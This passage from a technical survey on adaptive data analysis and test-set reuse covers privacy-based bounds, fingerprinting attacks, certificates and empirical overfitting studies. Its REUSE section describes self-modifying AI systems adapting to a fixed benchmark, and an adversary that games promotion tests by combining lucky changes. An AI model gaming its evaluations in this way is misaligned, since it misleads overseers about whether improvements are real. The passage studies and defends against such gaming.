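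Pure differential privacy, the case δ = 0, also limits max-information. Any two samples differ in at most n points. Changing them one at a time changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(εn), so the max-information is at most εn·log₂e. For independent draws, Dwork and colleagues prove a much better bound on the approximate form:

log₂e · ( ε²n/2 + ε·√( n·ln(2/β)/2 ) )

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the general bound is 144 bits, and the bound for independent draws is 3.1 bits.

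The difference matters when a private step follows another output, because the data points may no longer be independent once the analyst has seen that output. If a step with ten bits of output comes first, composition has to use the 144 bits for the private step. The counting argument instead gives a total of about 14 bits for the two steps. It holds each of the 1,024 possible outputs fixed, so that the private step still runs on independent draws, and combines the 1,024 cases with a union bound.

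### Approximate privacy and hypothesis tests

The bounds for pure privacy leave out Gaussian noise and the √k rule, both of which need a positive δ. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, closed this gap for independent draws. They proved that an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm with ε up to 1/2 has β-approximate max-information of order

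ε²n + n·√(δ/ε)

where β is e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n·√(δ/ε). The bound is useful only if δ is well below ε/n². For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.03, this means well below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the transfer theorem only needs δ to be of the order of the error times the failure probability. In return, the result covers any event, while the transfer theorem stops at low-sensitivity queries, which p-values are not.

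For hypothesis tests, Rogers and colleagues derive a simple correction. Suppose that the steps leading to the choice of test have β-approximate max-information b. To keep the probability of a false discovery below 5%, the analyst should reject the null hypothesis only if

p ≤ (0.05 − β)/2^b

On a fresh sample, a true null hypothesis would fail this stricter test with probability at most (0.05 − β)/2^b. Reusing the sample multiplies that probability by at most 2^b and adds at most β, so the total is at most 5%. In the example with 3.1 bits and β = 0.01, the analyst needs a p-value below 0.0048. The theorem for approximate privacy allows many more tests at the same correction, because the √k rule then applies.

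But the order of the steps matters for approximate privacy. Rogers and colleagues construct two steps, the first with a short output and the second approximately private, that together reveal the entire sample. As with Encrypermute, the first output destroys the independence that the second step's guarantee relies on. If the approximately private part comes first, any sequence of steps with bounded max-information can safely follow. Steps with pure privacy or short outputs can come in any order.

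### Mutual information and rare events

Max-information looks at the worst output. Mutual information, which already served to analyse Gaussian noise, is the average of log₂( Pr[x = s | y]/Pr[s] ) over all samples and outputs. Daniel Russo and James Zou (2016) used it to bound the average bias of statistics that an analyst selects after looking at the data. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky (2017) applied the approach to learning algorithms. For a statistical query chosen from an output that has I bits of mutual information with a sample of independent draws, the bound is

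| E[q(x) − q(P)] | ≤ √( I·ln 2 / (2n) )

With ten bits and 10,000 data points, the average bias is at most 1.9 percentage points. This bound is often easier to apply than a max-information bound, because averages are easier to compute than worst cases.

Mutual information is an average, though, so it can be small even when an algorithm occasionally reveals a lot. Suppose that fair coins decide the labels of the photographs, and an algorithm publishes the first hundred labels 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its mutual information with the sample is 0.01 × 100, or one bit. Whenever the analyst sees the labels, they hypothesise that the first hundred labels are exactly these. Such a hypothesis would be correct with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if it were fixed in advance, but this analyst is correct 1% of the time. If the max-information were one bit, the probability could at most double, to 2⁻⁹⁹.

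Smith gives the general limit. If a bad event has probability γ on a fresh sample, I bits of mutual information guarantee only that its probability on the reused sample is at most

(I + 1)/log₂(1/γ)

In the example this is 2/100, twice the true value, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of two. Approximate max-information depends on β, the chance of failure the analyst can tolerate. It is zero for β = 0.01, because the definition treats the 1% case as an exception, but nearly a hundred bits for β = 0.001.

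Rogers and colleagues show how to convert a bound on mutual information into one on approximate max-information. For any positive b, an output with I bits of mutual information has β-approximate max-information of at most b, where β = (I + 0.54)/b. For I = 1 and β = 0.01, b is 154 bits, which would require an extremely small p-value. The conversion still gives a substantially better correction for p-values than the one implied by Russo and Zou's result.

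### REUSE: feedback limited to promotions

AI systems that modify themselves face the leaderboard problem in an automated form. Such a system proposes changes to its own prompts, code or settings, tests them on a fixed benchmark and keeps those that score higher. The next proposals build on the results, so the system gradually adapts to the benchmark. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE that tells the system only which candidate it has promoted, if any. (Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu have studied feedback of a single bit for AI research agents.)

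In each round the system proposes up to K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current version on the same n tasks. It counts the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds and those on which only the current version succeeds. If the candidate is no better, it is the one that succeeds on each of these tasks with probability at most 1/2. The p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these tasks, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate succeeded on them.

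The required p-value depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. If p promotions have occurred before round t, there are C(t−1, p) ways to choose their rounds and K^p ways to choose the winning candidates. For a total failure probability β, each comparison therefore gets the error budget

δ(t, p) = β / ( t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) )

Summing this over all K candidates and all histories with p promotions gives β/( t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2) ). The sums of 1/(t(t+1)) over all rounds and of 1/((p+1)(p+2)) over all promotion counts are both 1, so the total is at most β. So with probability at least 1 − β, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, provided the system learns nothing else about the evaluation tasks.

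REUSE uses half of each budget for the test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With K = 8 and β = 0.05, a comparison has a budget of 0.0016 in the first round and 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ in round 200, after three promotions. If the two versions disagree on 500 of 10,000 tasks, the candidate must win about 70 more of those 500 than it loses to pass in the first round, and about 190 more to pass in round 200. The smallest improvement that can pass rises from 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

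The evidence required for promotion has to increase with the number of promotions. Sun and colleagues describe an adversary that overfits even though it sees only promotions. It gives each candidate a small real improvement and a random change that is useless on average, and sets the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to help on the evaluation tasks. Each promotion therefore identifies a lucky change. After enough promotions, the adversary submits a candidate that combines the lucky changes and has no new real improvement. This is the majority-vote attack with less information per round. For a broad class of threshold rules, stopping it requires the evidence threshold to grow with the number of promotions about as fast as it does in REUSE.

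Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine learning pipeline. The evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and they did 30 runs with different random seeds at each size. A promotion counted as false if it did not improve performance on 50,000 further examples that no method could access. The table shows REUSE and four of the seven methods they compared it with. Improvement is the final gain in accuracy over the starting system, in percentage points.

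| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Improvement | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best-scoring candidate | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Elite: build on one of the four best so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Split the 5% over all 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
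| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

Elite with 2,000 examples had the highest rate of false promotions, 20.7%, and REUSE had none. Splitting the 5% equally over all comparisons also produced none, even though that method ignores adaptivity and shows the language model every score. The experiment is therefore good evidence for strict tests, but it doesn't show that counting histories was necessary for this proposer.

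REUSE also had an advantage in its search, because it first improved a draft on separate development data and submitted it to the evaluation set only when it looked clearly better on the development data. In additional runs with 2,000 examples, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run, so its error budget stayed far larger than in the round-200 example. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it made only one promotion per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version.

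The false promotions did little damage to the final systems. Promoting the best-scoring candidate led to the same improvement as REUSE, although with 2,000 examples the evaluation set overstated it by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. REUSE adds a guarantee about the improvement. With 10,000 examples, a direct comparison between the final and starting systems certified an average gain of 5.33 points, out of a measured 7.19. With 2,000 examples, it certified 3.10 out of 7.02. The certified gain did not exceed the measured gain in any of the 60 runs.

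## How many adaptive questions one dataset can answer

With noisy answers, n data points support roughly n² adaptive queries at a fixed tolerance. Hardt and Ullman proved in 2014 that no efficient mechanism, private or not, can accurately answer about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered this limit to about n², matching what noisy answers achieve. In both proofs, the analyst uses the answers to work out which points are in the sample, then asks about the rest of the population.

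### Tracing the sample

The method comes from copyright protection. A *fingerprinting code*, devised by Dan Boneh and James Shaw, gives every buyer of a film a slightly different copy. If some buyers mix their copies and sell the result, the seller can compare it with the copies sold and identify at least one of the pirates. Here the buyers are the members of the population, the pirates are the n points in the sample, and the pirated film is the mechanism's list of answers.

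Take a population of 2,000n equally likely points. In each round, the analyst of Steinke and Ullman does the following:

1. Draw a number p between 0 and 1. Give each population point the value +1 with probability p, and −1 otherwise. (Using −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 only changes the scale.)
2. Ask for the average value, and round the answer to a = +1 or a = −1.
3. Update a score for every population point. If its value was +1, add a·√((1 − p)/p). If its value was −1, subtract a·√(p/(1 − p)).
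4. When a point's score passes a fixed threshold, conclude that it is in the sample and give it the value 0 in all later queries.

Suppose for now that the mechanism can read a query's values only at its own sample points. The query's values at all other points are then independent of the answer. Each round changes the score of a point outside the sample by an amount with mean 0 and variance 1, so after ℓ rounds the score is typically about √ℓ in size.

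The scores of the sample points have to rise. Let g(p) be the average rounded answer when the analyst has drawn p. At p = 1 every value is +1, so an accurate mechanism has g(1) = 1, and likewise g(0) = −1. For a given p, the scores of the sample points together rise by √(p(1 − p))·g′(p) on average. The analyst draws p with density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which cancels the square root. Apart from a small adjustment near 0 and 1, the average rise per round is therefore

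(1/π)·∫ g′(p) dp = (g(1) − g(0))/π = 2/π ≈ 0.64

Noise can change how g moves from −1 to 1, but not the total change. After ℓ rounds, the n sample points have gained an average of 0.64·ℓ/n each, while points outside the sample have moved randomly by about √ℓ. The sample points therefore stand out once ℓ is a large enough multiple of n², about 62n² for a gap of five standard deviations.

A mechanism could base all its answers on a single sample point, and then only that point would get a high score. Hardt and Ullman's attack therefore starts a new code after identifying each point. Each code takes about n² queries and there are about n points to find, so the attack needs about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman's attack uses one code throughout, and step 4 forces the mechanism to rely on points that the analyst has not yet identified. Eventually the analyst has identified every point, and the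 mechanism has no information about the values and can only guess.

The earlier attack ends with a separate query, asked once at most 500 sample points remain unidentified. The analyst tosses a coin to decide whether this query is 0 everywhere or 1 on a random 0.2% of the population, excluding the points already identified. In the second case, the query is still 0 on all 500 remaining sample points about 37% of the time, and the mechanism cannot distinguish it from the first. This proves an error of only 0.05 percentage points.

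The later result is far stronger. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, no efficient mechanism can, with 50% probability, keep its answers within 49.5 percentage points of the truth for even slightly more than half of the queries. Always answering 0.5 already keeps every answer within 50 points. However, the constants in the proof are loose, and the published attack takes about 400 trillion queries for a sample of 10,000 points.

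### Hiding the query from the mechanism

Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism *natural* if its answers depend only on a query's values at the sample points. A mechanism that returns sample averages, with or without added noise, is natural. Private multiplicative weights is not, because it also evaluates the query on its estimate of the population. Unless the attack takes further precautions, a mechanism that is not natural could easily escape it. The population is the numbers from 1 to 2,000n, so the mechanism could average the query over all of them and return the exact population average.

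The analyst prevents this with encryption. Each data point consists of a number i and a secret key for that number. A query contains an encrypted value for every i, and the key at a data point decrypts the query's value at that point. The mechanism has only the keys of its own sample points, so it can evaluate the query only at those points. The analyst has all the keys because the analyst chose the population.

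This argument makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. It also assumes that the mechanism runs in time polynomial in n and in the size of the data points and queries, because a mechanism with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. If each key is long enough to use a fresh part for every query, the limit of n² queries holds without either assumption, but each data point then needs about n² bits.

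Data points that large are plausible. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies with a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome. But the domain, the set of possible data points, has to be large in some way. If the sample is much larger than the domain, it resembles the population on every possible query, and no analyst can overfit.

Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive queries may as well be differentially private. Up to about n² queries, adding noise to the answers can keep them accurate and also protect privacy. Beyond that, an adaptation of the same attack recovers about 99% of the sample from any efficient mechanism whose answers stay close to the sample averages.

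### The dependence on the tolerance

The attacks imply that k adaptive queries require at least about √k/α data points, whereas the noise mechanisms use √k/α². Bassily and colleagues called the 1/α² dependence optimal because even a single fixed query needs 1/α² points. That requires a 1/α² term in the bound, but it doesn't require the term to multiply √k.

It turns out that it does not. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, gave a mechanism that needs only about

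√k/α + 1/α²

data points, up to logarithmic factors, and verified their results in the proof checker Lean. With a million data points and a tolerance of two percentage points, the older formula allows 160,000 queries and the new one 400 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. Up to about 1/α² queries, or 2,500 at this tolerance, adaptivity costs nothing except logarithmic factors. Those factors are an unspecified power of log(k/(αβ)), so the theorem does not yet say how much data a real analysis would need.

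To get by with less data than the earlier mechanisms, the new one must also be allowed to stray from the sample averages in some of its answers. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, recount a result from *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* that a mechanism needs √k/α² points if its answers must be close to both the sample averages and the population averages. Every mechanism that relies on the transfer theorem is subject to this bound, because closeness to the sample is one of the theorem's conditions.

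The distinction between accuracy on the sample and accuracy on the population also matters on small domains for private multiplicative weights, whose sample size depends on |X|, the number of possible data points. Lyu and Talwar proved that this method's sample size, √(log|X|)·log k/α³, is the best possible up to a factor of log(1/α) if the answers must be accurate on the sample too. For accuracy on the population alone, they could prove only a lower bound with α² in place of α³. Gribelyuk and colleagues later found a mechanism that needs only √(log|X|)/α² samples, up to logarithmic factors, so the weaker lower bound is nearly tight.

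The table leaves out constants, and the entries for the 2026 mechanism also leave out logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Data that suffice | Data that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance | log k/α² | log k/α² |
| Adaptive, efficient mechanism (Bassily and colleagues) | √k/α² | √k/α + 1/α² |
| Adaptive, counting data only (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √k/α + 1/α² | √k/α + 1/α² |
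| Adaptive, small domain, unlimited computation | √(log\|X\|)·log k/α³, improved to √(log\|X\|)/α² | √(log\|X\|)·log k/α² |

The third row has its own line because the theorem of Gribelyuk and colleagues counts data points and not running time.

The last row does not contradict the limit of n² queries. The attack on efficient mechanisms uses a domain too large for private multiplicative weights to list in polynomial time. The attack on mechanisms with unlimited computing power uses data points of about n² bits, so √(log|X|) is about as large as n and private multiplicative weights no longer has enough data.

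### Whether a mechanism needs randomness

Every mechanism known to answer n² queries in general uses random numbers, either as noise or to draw subsamples. Cohen and colleagues found that whether this randomness is necessary depends on the analyst's computing power. An analyst with unlimited computing power can use O(n log n) queries to make any deterministic mechanism err by more than ten percentage points, with probability at least 90%. Returning exact sample averages stays accurate to within a fixed tolerance for about n queries, so against such an analyst, other deterministic mechanisms can improve on this number by at most a logarithmic factor.

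The attack works by halving. Take a deterministic natural mechanism and a population of N = 20n equally likely numbers. The analyst can run the mechanism's code on every possible sample and keep a list of the samples that would have produced all the answers so far. The list starts with Nⁿ entries. To shorten it, the analyst uses *threshold queries*, where q_j is 1 on the numbers up to j and 0 on the rest:

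1. For every j from 0 to N, compute the answer to q_j that each sample on the list would lead to.
2. The query q₀ is 0 everywhere and q_N is 1 everywhere, so accurate answers to them are close to 0 and 1. Somewhere in between there is a j at which most samples give an answer of at most 0.5 to q_j, but most give an answer above 0.5 to q_{j+1}.
3. These two queries differ only at the number j + 1. The mechanism is natural, so the answer can change only for samples that contain this number. If few samples do, then the list is split almost evenly between answers above and below 0.5.
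4. Submit the query at which this split occurs. Whatever the mechanism answers, many samples on the list are inconsistent with it, and the analyst deletes them.

Numbers that occur in at least 80% of the listed samples would make step 3 fail, so the analyst gives them the value 1 in every threshold query. At most 1.25n of the 20n numbers are this common, too few to affect the argument much. One of the two neighbouring queries then removes at least a tenth of the list, unless the mechanism has already given a wrong answer.

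When a single sample is left, the analyst knows it completely. A query that is 1 on this sample and 0 elsewhere has the same values at the sample points as a query that is 1 everywhere, so a natural deterministic mechanism must give both the same answer. But the true average is at most 5% for the first query and 100% for the second.

For n = 10,000, the proof needs about 1.2 million queries, compared with n² = 100 million. Nobody could carry out the attack, because even for n = 100 the first list has about 10³³⁰ entries.

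Extending the result to mechanisms that are not natural was harder. Encryption no longer works, because a deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted values as a source of random bits. Instead, the analyst hides each population point at a random place in a very long row of possible data points and fills in the rest of the query with coin flips. If the rows are long enough, the rounded answers hardly depend on where any one point is hidden. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues had published a weaker version that needed either a vastly larger domain or a random function that both sides could consult. They obtained the final proof with an AI model, ChatGPT (Astra 6), then edited and verified it.

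This analyst has to be tailored to the mechanism, whereas Steinke and Ullman's single analyst defeats all efficient mechanisms. The tailoring is unavoidable because a randomised mechanism amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. A single analyst who defeated every deterministic mechanism in n log n queries would therefore defeat every randomised one too, but some randomised mechanisms can answer about n² queries accurately.

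A small amount of randomness only slightly increases the number of queries a mechanism can answer. If the mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst can treat them as additional unknowns and make it fail after O(n log n + b) queries. Answering n² queries from such an analyst therefore requires nearly n² random bits.

Against an analyst with realistic computing power, the mechanism needs no randomness of its own if pseudorandom generators exist. These algorithms stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. The short string can come from the data. The mechanism cuts half of the sample into blocks and compares the two halves of each block alphabetically. Since the draws are independent, either half is equally likely to come first, so each comparison gives a fair coin flip. The mechanism then stretches these bits and uses them to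 generate noise for answers from the other half of the sample. If nearly all data points are identical, it can instead evaluate each query at the most common point.

This restores the limit of about n² queries. If an efficient analyst could make the mechanism fail with pseudorandom noise but not with truly random noise, then running the analyst and mechanism together would distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones. Researchers had known this argument informally since the early work on the subject, and Cohen and colleagues wrote out the proof. Ordinary software random-number generators are therefore sufficient in practice, as long as they are cryptographically secure and the analyst does not learn the seed.

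### An analyst who knows too much

The analyst in these proofs plants secrets in the population, such as the encryption keys, so the limit of n² might seem to come from the secrets rather than from adaptivity.

In 2023, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Eliad Tsfadia tested this with a "balanced" model. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, one party chooses the population and a separate party attacks the mechanism, so the population can no longer contain secrets that only the attacker knows. Answering more than about n² queries is hard in this model too.

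The attacker in the balanced model is still trying to make the mechanism fail, though. Hardt and Ullman suggest that preventing false discovery in collaborative research may be inherently difficult, but their theorem is weak evidence for that. With 10,000 data points, n² is 100 million queries, far more than the 1,785 submissions in the Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt examined. With 100 patients, n² is only 10,000. An automated search can easily ask that many questions, but the proofs give no reason to think that an ordinary search would ask the damaging ones.

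### Data that are not independent

If the data points depend on one another, even fixed queries can be impossible to answer, as when the sample consists of n copies of one number. In 2016 Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund proposed excluding such cases by letting the analyst submit only *concentrated* queries, whose average on a fresh dataset is very likely to be close to the true average. A query is (ε, γ)-concentrated if these averages differ by ε or more with probability at most γ. Fixed queries are then easy to answer, because the sample average is, by definition, very likely to be accurate.

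Rapoport and colleagues study mechanisms that return the sample average plus independent noise from a fixed distribution. They prove that when ε and γ are about as small as they would be for independent data, for example ε = 1/√n, such mechanisms can answer only about n adaptive concentrated queries, up to logarithmic factors. With independent data, the same kind of mechanism can answer about n².

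The counterexample divides the domain into √n groups. A sample contains one random element from each group, repeated √n times. With n = 10,000, that makes 100 different elements with 100 copies each. Every query is zero outside a single group, so its sample average always lies between 0 and 1/√n and the query is automatically concentrated. But a scoring method like the one for fingerprinting codes can still use the answers to identify which element of the group is in the sample. The sample holds only √n independent draws, and the square of √n is n.

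Rapoport and colleagues also give a noise mechanism that nearly reaches this limit, and their analysis is simpler than Bassily and Freund's. The impossibility proof covers only added noise, so a mechanism that works another way might still do better. When a dataset contains many near-copies, such as several scans of each patient, the result is a good reason not to count every record as a separate data point when working out how many queries the data can support.

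### Checking an analysis with less data

Running an adaptive analysis of k questions takes about √k data points at a fixed tolerance, but checking a finished analysis takes only about log k. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, use this difference to develop a method for publishing results that others can verify on their own data.

For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of the k answers it received. A user reproduces all k queries by rerunning the algorithm with these answers in place of the data. The user then compares each published answer with the average on a fresh sample. The publisher fixed the certificate before the user used that sample, so the union bound for fixed queries applies. About 13,000 data points again suffice to estimate a thousand averages to within two percentage points.

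The user doesn't have to trust the publisher or have data from the same population. For example, a hospital might check a certificate that a company produced from other patients' records. If every answer agrees with the hospital's data, then with high probability the algorithm could validly have reached the same result on the hospital's own population. If the populations differ in a way that matters to the algorithm, the check fails.

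Algorithms that use random numbers are harder to certify, because a dishonest publisher could try many random strings and keep one that gives a convenient result. Ngo and Kim prevent this by hashing the earlier part of the certificate to produce the random bits. Their proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. The protection weakens exponentially with the number of stages at which the algorithm draws new random bits, so their theorem covers only a constant number of stages.

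The method saves data but not computing time, since the user has to rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim show that no general shortcut exists for a broad class of such protocols. In these protocols, checking that a classifier is nearly the best in a collection with VC dimension d takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with √d.

The small data requirement also depends on the certificate being final. If a publisher revises a rejected analysis in response to the user's report and resubmits it for a check on the same sample, the new queries are adaptive again, and the bound for fixed queries does not cover them.

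## How much overfitting from reuse is found in practice

Machine learning researchers have tested their models on the same few datasets for years, without noise, budgets or any other protection. In the worst case, this reuse could badly inflate their scores. Since 2019, several groups have measured the inflation and found little in most settings.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and 10,000 for ImageNet (a thousand classes). Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues took images from the original sources, gave human labellers the original instructions, and ran existing classifiers on the old and new test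 sets.

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop has three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old population) + (accuracy on the old population − accuracy on the new one) + (accuracy on the new population − new score)

The difference in accuracy between the original test set and the new one combines overfitting from reuse, a shift in the data, and the sampling error of the new test set, which is about one point at most.

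Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers, because one is not enough to tell the first two parts apart. The later, better classifiers lost less accuracy on the new test set, and the rankings barely changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after more tuning on the old test set. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

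These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time has few images left near the limit of its skill. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that allows for this, in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(skill − difficulty). If the new images are all harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper's main table fit this well, with falls of 0.42 to 0.47 and no trend from the weakest to the strongest. For the eight ImageNet classifiers, the fall is 0.31 to 0.36 and tends to be larger for the better ones. This difference is about 1.5 points of accuracy for the best classifier, so reuse could have had a small effect.

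A shift in the data could easily be large enough to explain the rest. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of images. All the images were correctly labelled, but the versions differed in how many labellers had agreed that an image showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the version closest to the original in labeller agreement, 3.2 points lower for the second, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the highest agreement.

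They could not rule out that every classifier had lost about the same number of points because of reuse. Testing for that requires old and new data from exactly the same population.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide data on overfitting from reuse because each test set is split at random into a public and a private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

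The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private scores were nearly equal across all submissions. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that its public–private split was not properly random. Two more competitions showed large gaps among the top tenth of submissions. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other competitions, the gaps were typically below one percentage point.

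One speech recognition competition received 24,263 submissions on a public test set of 3,171 examples. With that many random classifiers, the majority-vote attack would score nearly 99% on random binary labels. Yet the leading submissions tended to do slightly better on the private data than on the public data. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of the leading submissions were too high by about one point.

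There were still signs of adaptation. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated the probability that a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Small probabilities were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. They were least common among teams' first submissions, which had no earlier feedback to adapt to. Reuse would produce this pattern. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and similar submissions tend to have similar gaps.

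Kaggle may also show less overfitting than other settings, because competitors know that the private score decides the ranking and that overfitting to the public score can lose them a prize. Researchers who publish a score on a public benchmark are not usually tested again on separate data.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured how much a developer gains by breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They tuned *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. In each run they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They then compared the test scores of two models, the one that did best on the test set and the one that did best on the validation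 set. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

The table shows three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small synthetic task, and MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The ranges cover the eight architectures.

| Benchmark | Gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gain |
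|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.76–2.54 points | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.21–1.41 points | 13% |

In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same model was best on both sets. The ranking of the architectures did not change on CIFAR-10 or MNIST-1D, and on MRPC only one neighbouring pair swapped places. When Fregonara and colleagues evaluated the selected CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' new test set, the advantage of tuning on the test set disappeared.

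They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it. But the rankings hold only if everyone does the same. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beats RoBERTa by 0.27 points when both are tuned on validation data. If RoBERTa alone were tuned on the test set, it would appear to win by 0.90 points.

The experiment also provides little evidence about adaptive reuse. Random search picks all 30 settings without using any scores, so the analyst only chooses the best from a fixed list, which the ordinary union bound already covers. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that uses earlier results to choose later settings could overfit more.

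Ordinary hyperparameter tuning can also overfit the validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises the effect as usually mild but sometimes severe enough to make the final settings worse than the defaults. Using five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single holdout set reduced it substantially.

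### Four explanations for mild overfitting

One explanation is that the models people submit are very similar. Suppose that a new classifier agrees with an old one on 95% of 10,000 test images. Their scores can differ only because of the other 5%, and the standard deviation of that difference is at most √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. For two random classifiers with two labels, which disagree on half the images, it is 0.71 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds that become tighter as the agreement between models increases. Recht and colleagues found that neural networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation. But the similarity comes from how developers usually work, and it would not prevent overfitting by an analyst who deliberately submitted very different models.

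Feldman, Frostig and Hardt suggested instead that having many classes limits overfitting. On 10,000 images, the majority vote of 1,000 random classifiers gains 10 percentage points of accuracy with two labels, but only about four with ten labels, from 10% to 14%, and about 0.1 with a thousand. A score gives less information about each image's label when there are more possible wrong labels. This may have reduced overfitting on ImageNet, but it can't be the main reason for the low overfitting found in practice, because tasks with two classes also show little. The Kaggle study included competitions scored by AUC, which applies to two classes, and Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting on two-class tasks when their research agents saw only scores. An attacker who starts with a good model can also narrow many images down to two plausible labels, which removes much of the protection that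 many classes provide.

Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt argued in 2019 that real analysts are not adversaries. They studied "natural analysts" who, for example, give more weight to recent results than to old ones. Such an analyst would find it hard to carry out the majority-vote attack, which gives the first score as much weight as the thousandth. Their model covers procedures such as gradient descent and falls between an analyst who fixes all questions in advance and a worst-case analyst. But an analyst can overfit without trying to. In the synthetic holdout experiment by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst who used an ordinary feature-selection procedure reached 63% accuracy on coin-flip labels.

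The fourth explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang propose describing a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from results on the test set. If the expert can rebuild the model from b bits, the counting bound for b-bit outputs applies, however many experiments led to the model. Even a research project influenced by thousands of test scores might produce a familiar network with a particular optimiser and learning rate.

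### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

AI research agents make this last explanation testable, because a new agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used three agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus. The *explorer* trained models for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each. The *compressor* read the explorer's records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The *reproducer* received only this prompt and the training data, and had to rebuild the model.

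The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene-expression data, sentence sentiment, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and the prediction of human preferences. Bertran and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints where an explorer had set a new record. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation result was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts mattered. In a separate test on language modelling, a prompt of 16 tokens preserved the full performance, but one of eight tokens did not.

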